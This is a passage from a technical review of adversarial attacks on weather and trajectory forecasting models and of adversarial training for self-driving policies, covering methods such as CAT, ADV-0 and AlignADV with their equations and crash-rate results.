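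Even a statistical test with perfect knowledge of the normal error would have caught only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. But the researchers altered the finished grid, whereas a real attacker would have to alter measurements before weather services combine them with other data. Weather services also issue new forecasts regularly, so the attacker would have to sustain the deception from one forecast to the next, as in attacks on consecutive trajectory forecasts.

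Later attacks on other weather models place more emphasis on realistic changes:

- Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet with smooth changes limited to certain variables and regions.
- Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, changed forecasts at chosen places while trying to leave the rest of the map alone. They put larger changes into the fine detail of the input and smaller ones into its broad patterns.
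- Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, altered GraphCast's forecasts so that separate tracking software reported a false cyclone path. That software provides no gradients, so they trained a neural network to imitate it.

Adversarial training appears to be untested on both these weather models and the pretrained time-series models. Imgrund and colleagues expect it to require too much computation or to reduce accuracy. GenCast normally trains on single denoising steps, whereas one of their attacks needs gradients through 400. A weaker attack, with two iterations against only the next 12 hours, would need four denoising steps, but training on weak attacks risks catastrophic overfitting.

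### When a false reading also affects the future

In finance, an attacker may change the real world as well as the data, as a car does when it really drives the altered path. Dang-Nhu and colleagues consider a trader whose trades move a stock's price, but they score the altered forecasts against prices recorded without those trades. Other traders would react to the new price, so the recorded future prices may no longer be the right ones to compare against. The same problem arises if someone trades other stocks to mislead a forecast for the target stock.

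A tampered sensor can also put false values in Y, the recorded future, if it supplies both the input and the later record. Training would then need an independent measurement as its target. Deng and colleagues mention a French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport, where unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather.

Weather adds a further difficulty because small differences in the atmosphere can grow into large ones, so even a perfect physical simulation might predict the wrong storm track if it started from false measurements. Arif and colleagues point out that FourCastNet's average forecast hardly changes under random noise, but an attacker searches for the most harmful change to the input. Running the same altered input through a conventional physics-based model would help show how much of the error comes from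 the learned model and how much from the atmosphere's sensitivity.

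## Training driving policies against adversarial traffic

Min-max training can also improve a driving policy, the program that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking. The adversary controls how another vehicle moves and leaves the sensor readings accurate. Here, a trajectory forecaster supplies the adversary with moves that a real driver might make.

The policy learns by trial and error in a simulator, which awards points for progress and deducts them for collisions. The expected total over a drive is the return, J. The objective is

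max over π of min over f ∈ F of J(π, f)

where π is the policy, f the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, and F the set of allowed behaviours. The maximum and minimum have swapped places because a policy should raise its return, whereas a forecaster should lower its loss. F does the job that S does for altered histories. If F had no limits, another car could simply ram the policy's car from behind, and every policy would score badly.

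Training against adversarial traffic avoids outdated targets. It doesn't need a recorded future Y, because the simulator computes what happens after the policy responds.

### CAT

In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, the name stands for closed-loop adversarial training, in which the attacks keep adapting to the policy as it learns. The researchers loaded 500 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and made one vehicle in each scene the opponent. For each training drive, the program does the following:

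1. DenseTNT, a forecaster, proposes several paths for the opponent and gives each a probability.
2. The program checks which of these paths would have hit the policy's car in its most recent drives through the same scene.
3. The opponent follows the path with the highest score, and the policy drives against it and learns from the result.
4. The program stores the new drive for the next round of scoring.

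The score of path i is

p_i · Σ_j q_j · c_ij

where p_i is the forecaster's probability for the path and q_j is the weight of recent drive j. The last factor, c_ij, is 0 if the cars never touch and α^k if they first touch at step k. Since α is at most 1, later collisions count less, because forecasts become less certain with time.

Suppose five recent drives have equal weight and α = 1. A path with probability 0.3 that hits one of them scores 0.06. A path with probability 0.1 that hits all five scores 0.10, so the opponent chooses the less likely path. The stored drives do not change in response to the new path, so the policy may be able to avoid a collision by braking even when the path hits all five.

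### How ADV-0 chooses and updates its attacks

CAT looks only for collisions, although the policy also earns points for progress, and its forecaster never changes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which changes both. Its adversary is a probability distribution q over the opponent's paths. It tries to lower the policy's return but pays a penalty for departing from normal traffic:

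minimize over q:  E_q[ J(π, Y) ] + τ · KL( q ‖ p )

Here Y is the opponent's path, and p, the traffic prior, is the distribution that the forecaster learned from recorded driving. The solution is

q(Y | X) ∝ p(Y | X) · exp( −J(π, Y)/τ )

where X is the map and the traffic so far. A path becomes more likely the more it hurts the policy, but a path that hardly any driver would take stays rare unless it does great damage. The temperature τ sets the balance between the two.

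Computing q exactly would require a simulated drive against every possible path. ADV-0 instead takes 32 candidates from DenseTNT and estimates the return against each from the policy's five latest drives. The estimate uses simple rules: one point per metre of progress, 10 for arriving, and −10 for crashing or leaving the road. The program then picks candidate k at random with probability

w_k = exp(−J_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(−J_j/τ)

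The table gives these probabilities for three candidates, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Opponent's path | Estimated return | Probability at τ = 0.1 | Probability at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in sharply | 0.3 | 72.7% | 34.7% |
| Brakes suddenly | 0.4 | 26.8% | 34.0% |
| Stays in its lane | 0.8 | 0.5% | 31.4% |

At τ = 0.1, the setting used in the experiments, the policy mostly meets the two dangerous paths. At τ = 5, the choice of path is almost random, as the researchers describe. They presumably rescale the returns too, because otherwise one metre of progress would change a path's weight by a factor of about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, and the program would nearly always choose the worst path.

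The weights omit the traffic prior because the candidates already come from the traffic model. Omitting it is exact only if the model proposes each path in proportion to its probability.

As the policy improves, fewer of the forecaster's usual paths cause it trouble. After every five policy updates, ADV-0 therefore updates the forecaster by preference learning. The program forms pairs of candidates from the same scene whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and whose paths are more than 2 metres apart. It prefers the path with the lower return, Y_w, to the other, Y_l, and minimizes

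−log sigmoid( β · [ log( G(Y_w)/G₀(Y_w) ) − log( G(Y_l)/G₀(Y_l) ) ] )

where G is the current forecaster, G₀ the original one and β a constant. The loss falls when G makes the harmful path more likely, relative to G₀, than the harmless one. The comparison with G₀ discourages the forecaster from drifting far from normal traffic. The program then holds the new forecaster fixed while the policy trains against it, using any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

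Such alternating updates can circle without settling, as in a GAN, but none of five runs extended to 2 million simulation steps diverged.

The rough estimates of the return were also good enough. The researchers checked them against 12,800 simulated drives in which the policy could react. The program identified the worst candidate path 61% of the time. The policy's return averaged 29.9 against the chosen paths, compared with 27.6 against the worst paths and 43.2 against random ones. Choosing paths by collisions alone caused more crashes but left a higher return of 34.6, because it missed failures such as leaving the road or getting stuck.

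### Crash rates in simulation

The researchers trained policies on 400 Waymo scenes and tested them on 100 others. The table gives the percentage of test drives that ended in a crash, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms. The last column also includes attacks from hand-written rules and from SAGE, a generator designed to let users choose the balance between danger and realism (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*).

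| Training traffic | Recorded traffic | CAT attacks | ADV-0 attacks | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 32.0 |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 28.7 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| ADV-0, forecaster fixed | 16.7 | 29.9 | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.0 |

ADV-0 did best in every column, including under CAT's own attacks. Updating the forecaster lowered the average crash rate by 1.8 points, but about half of that gain came from TD3, whose crash rate fell by 5.9 points. The rates for the other five learning algorithms fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

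These policies also improved in ordinary traffic, whereas adversarially trained forecasters usually become less accurate on unaltered histories. With ADV-0, the policies completed 74.2% of the route in recorded traffic, up from 69.2%. One likely reason is that with only 400 scenes, the attacks add useful variety. Avoiding other cars is also part of ordinary driving, whereas learning to ignore false positions doesn't help a forecaster when every position is correct.

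The crash rates are useful for comparing training methods, but they are not estimates of safety on the road. A car that crashed in 16% of ordinary nine-second drives would be unfit for traffic. Some of these crashes probably happen because the replayed vehicles cannot brake or swerve, as in RobustTraj's planner test. The opponent also follows a path fixed before the drive begins. The policies sense their surroundings through a simplified simulated lidar with 30 beams, so the tests do not cover mistakes in recognising objects from camera images.

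A second test used rare, dangerous situations found in other Waymo recordings, with surrounding vehicles that could react. Policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of drives, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic alone. This is better evidence about real conflicts because the situations didn't come from an attack generator. But each category of situation seems to contain only about 16 to 37 scenes, and the near-miss rate doesn't count crashes.

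The researchers also prove a lower bound on the return in real traffic:

J(π, real) ≥ J(π, adversarial) − ( √2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( E[ KL(G ‖ G₀) ] )

Here V_max is the highest possible return, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. The bound assumes that real traffic stays close to what is plausible under the original forecaster. It is also far too loose to guarantee anything in practice, because the subtracted term is about 70 times V_max with the experiments' γ of 0.99 and the drift of 0.27 that the researchers report after 2 million steps.

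Results may also depend on the simulator. The gains for CAT and ADV-0 were measured in MetaDrive, but *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CAT in another simulator, CARLA. In difficult traffic on one map, the CAT-trained policy crashed in 50% of drives, compared with 37% for a policy trained without an adversary. It also did worse on a second map and slightly better on a third. A policy trained with the paper's own method, in which a vision-language model edits another vehicle's path during training, crashed in 13% of drives on the first map. These figures are uncertain because each method had only three training runs, but they suggest that adversarial traffic does not always help.

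### Attacks that are too strong or out of date

A policy learns which actions lead to better results by trying them. If an opponent swerves into the car from the next lane and no manoeuvre can prevent the crash, braking and steering lead to the same penalty. The policy then learns nothing from the drive about how to avoid accidents, though it may still learn to stay out of traffic altogether.

For example, suppose crossing a junction earns 20 points, a crash costs 10 and waiting earns nothing. If a share u of the training drives contains an opponent that will hit any car that crosses, the expected return from crossing is

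20(1 − u) − 10u = 20 − 30u

When u is above two thirds, a policy that cannot tell the drives apart does best by always waiting. On a real road, where such opponents are very rare, this policy would block the junction.

ADV-0's temperature is meant to prevent this. When the researchers set it close to zero, so that the opponent always took the worst path, the policy learned less well. They suggest that the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. Nie and colleagues warn that extremely unlikely attacks can make a policy too cautious, so they start with realistic behaviour and gradually make the attacks more aggressive and frequent.

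An adversary that stops adapting causes a different problem. In one ADV-0 experiment, the researchers updated the forecaster once, using the weaknesses of the untrained policy, and then kept it fixed. All policies in this comparison learned with TD3.

| Adversary | Crash rate | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% |
| Updated once, before training | 37.8% | 71.8% |
| Updated throughout training | 25.5% | 74.3% |

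The policy trained against the outdated adversary crashed more than the one trained without attacks, probably because it learned to handle its early weaknesses but never practised against the ones it developed later. It wasn't timid, since it also completed more of the route.

### Choosing scenes from which a policy can learn

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, address both problems with a method called AlignADV. They require every attack to be survivable:

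max over π of J(π, scene) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum safe return. Nobody can test every possible policy, so the researchers use a rule-based expert driver. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. Before policy training begins, preference learning teaches DenseTNT to favour solvable attacks over unsolvable ones.

This reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks remained dangerous, since the shortest time to collision (how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current motion) still averaged about 0.58 seconds.

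Unsolvable paths were therefore rare even before the change, at about 4%. But that figure seems to cover every candidate path, since the totals match 32 candidates for each of the 480 scenes. An adversary that picks the most dangerous candidate will probably choose an unsolvable one more than 4% of the time.

The expert also has access to the other vehicles' exact future positions, so it can brake before a sudden swerve begins. A policy that sees the swerve only once it has started may be unable to avoid a collision in some scenes where the expert can.

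The second part of AlignADV decides which scenes to practise. A neural network predicts the probability that the current policy will get through each scene. Its inputs include a "behavioural fingerprint", the steering and acceleration that the policy chooses in 149 standard situations. The program then samples scenes in proportion to

1 − predicted probability of success

A scene with a predicted success rate of 20% comes up eight times as often as one with a predicted rate of 90%. This rule works only if unsolvable scenes are removed first, because the policy would otherwise practice on them most. The network's predictions are right 73% of the time overall. In the tenth of cases where it predicts the lowest chance of success, the policy fails 88.5% of the time.

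The researchers trained TD3 policies on 382 scenes and tested them on 98.

| Training | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% |
| Solvable attacks, random order | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted success | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% |

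Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 points, or about one test scene, which is less than the variation between training runs. The gain in route completion was larger relative to that variation, as one would expect from a less timid policy. Choosing scenes by predicted success lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by another 3 points.

AlignADV also brought the crash rate in normal traffic below 16% in about 564,000 training steps, 40.6% fewer than the 950,000 CAT needed. This count leaves out preparation, such as running many saved policies through the scenes to train the predictor.

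### Adversarial predictions in the planner

Zhao and Soatto argue that robustness should come from planning while the car is driving, because attacks prepared in advance may not resemble what it later meets. Their planner considers several candidate plans. For each one, a diffusion forecaster produces two ordinary predictions and eight steered towards a collision with that plan. The planner then chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost:

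cost = 0.2 · (average over ordinary predictions) + 0.8 · (average over adversarial predictions)

They compared this mixture with planners that used only ordinary predictions. In one set of tests, a pedestrian either ran or walked slowly across the road. The car had to slow down for the runner but speed up slightly to pass before the slow walker reached its lane. If the car slowed down for the walker, a collision was likely, because the pedestrian would step into its lane too late for it to stop. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The last column also covers scenes with more vehicles and with drivers who ran red lights.

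| How the planner judges a plan | Running pedestrian | Slow pedestrian | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ordinary prediction | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.5 |
| Average of the costlier half | 68.3 | 100.0 | 83.5 |
| Worst prediction | 91.9 | 49.0 | 79.4 |
| Mixture with adversarial predictions | 74.2 | 100.0 | 86.6 |

Planning for the worst prediction worked well with the runner, but with the slow walker it led to timid driving, which was itself dangerous. Using only adversarial predictions also failed, scoring 62.1 on the pedestrian tests compared with 87.1 for the mixture. As in training, the adversary is useful only if ordinary behaviour also gets some weight.

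These tests cover a few hand-built situations. Zhao and Soatto did not include a planner trained on adversarial traffic, so their experiments do not test their objection to such training. The ADV-0 results partly address that objection, since ADV-0's policies also did better against attack generators not used in their training. But CAT, SAGE and ADV-0 all build on DenseTNT, so the unfamiliar attacks may have been similar to those used in training.

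In ADV-0, fine-tuning against adversarial traffic also lowered the crash rates of two existing planners, from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. Planners trained this way could still check their candidate plans against adversarial predictions while driving, but they would have to generate a separate set of predictions for every plan.
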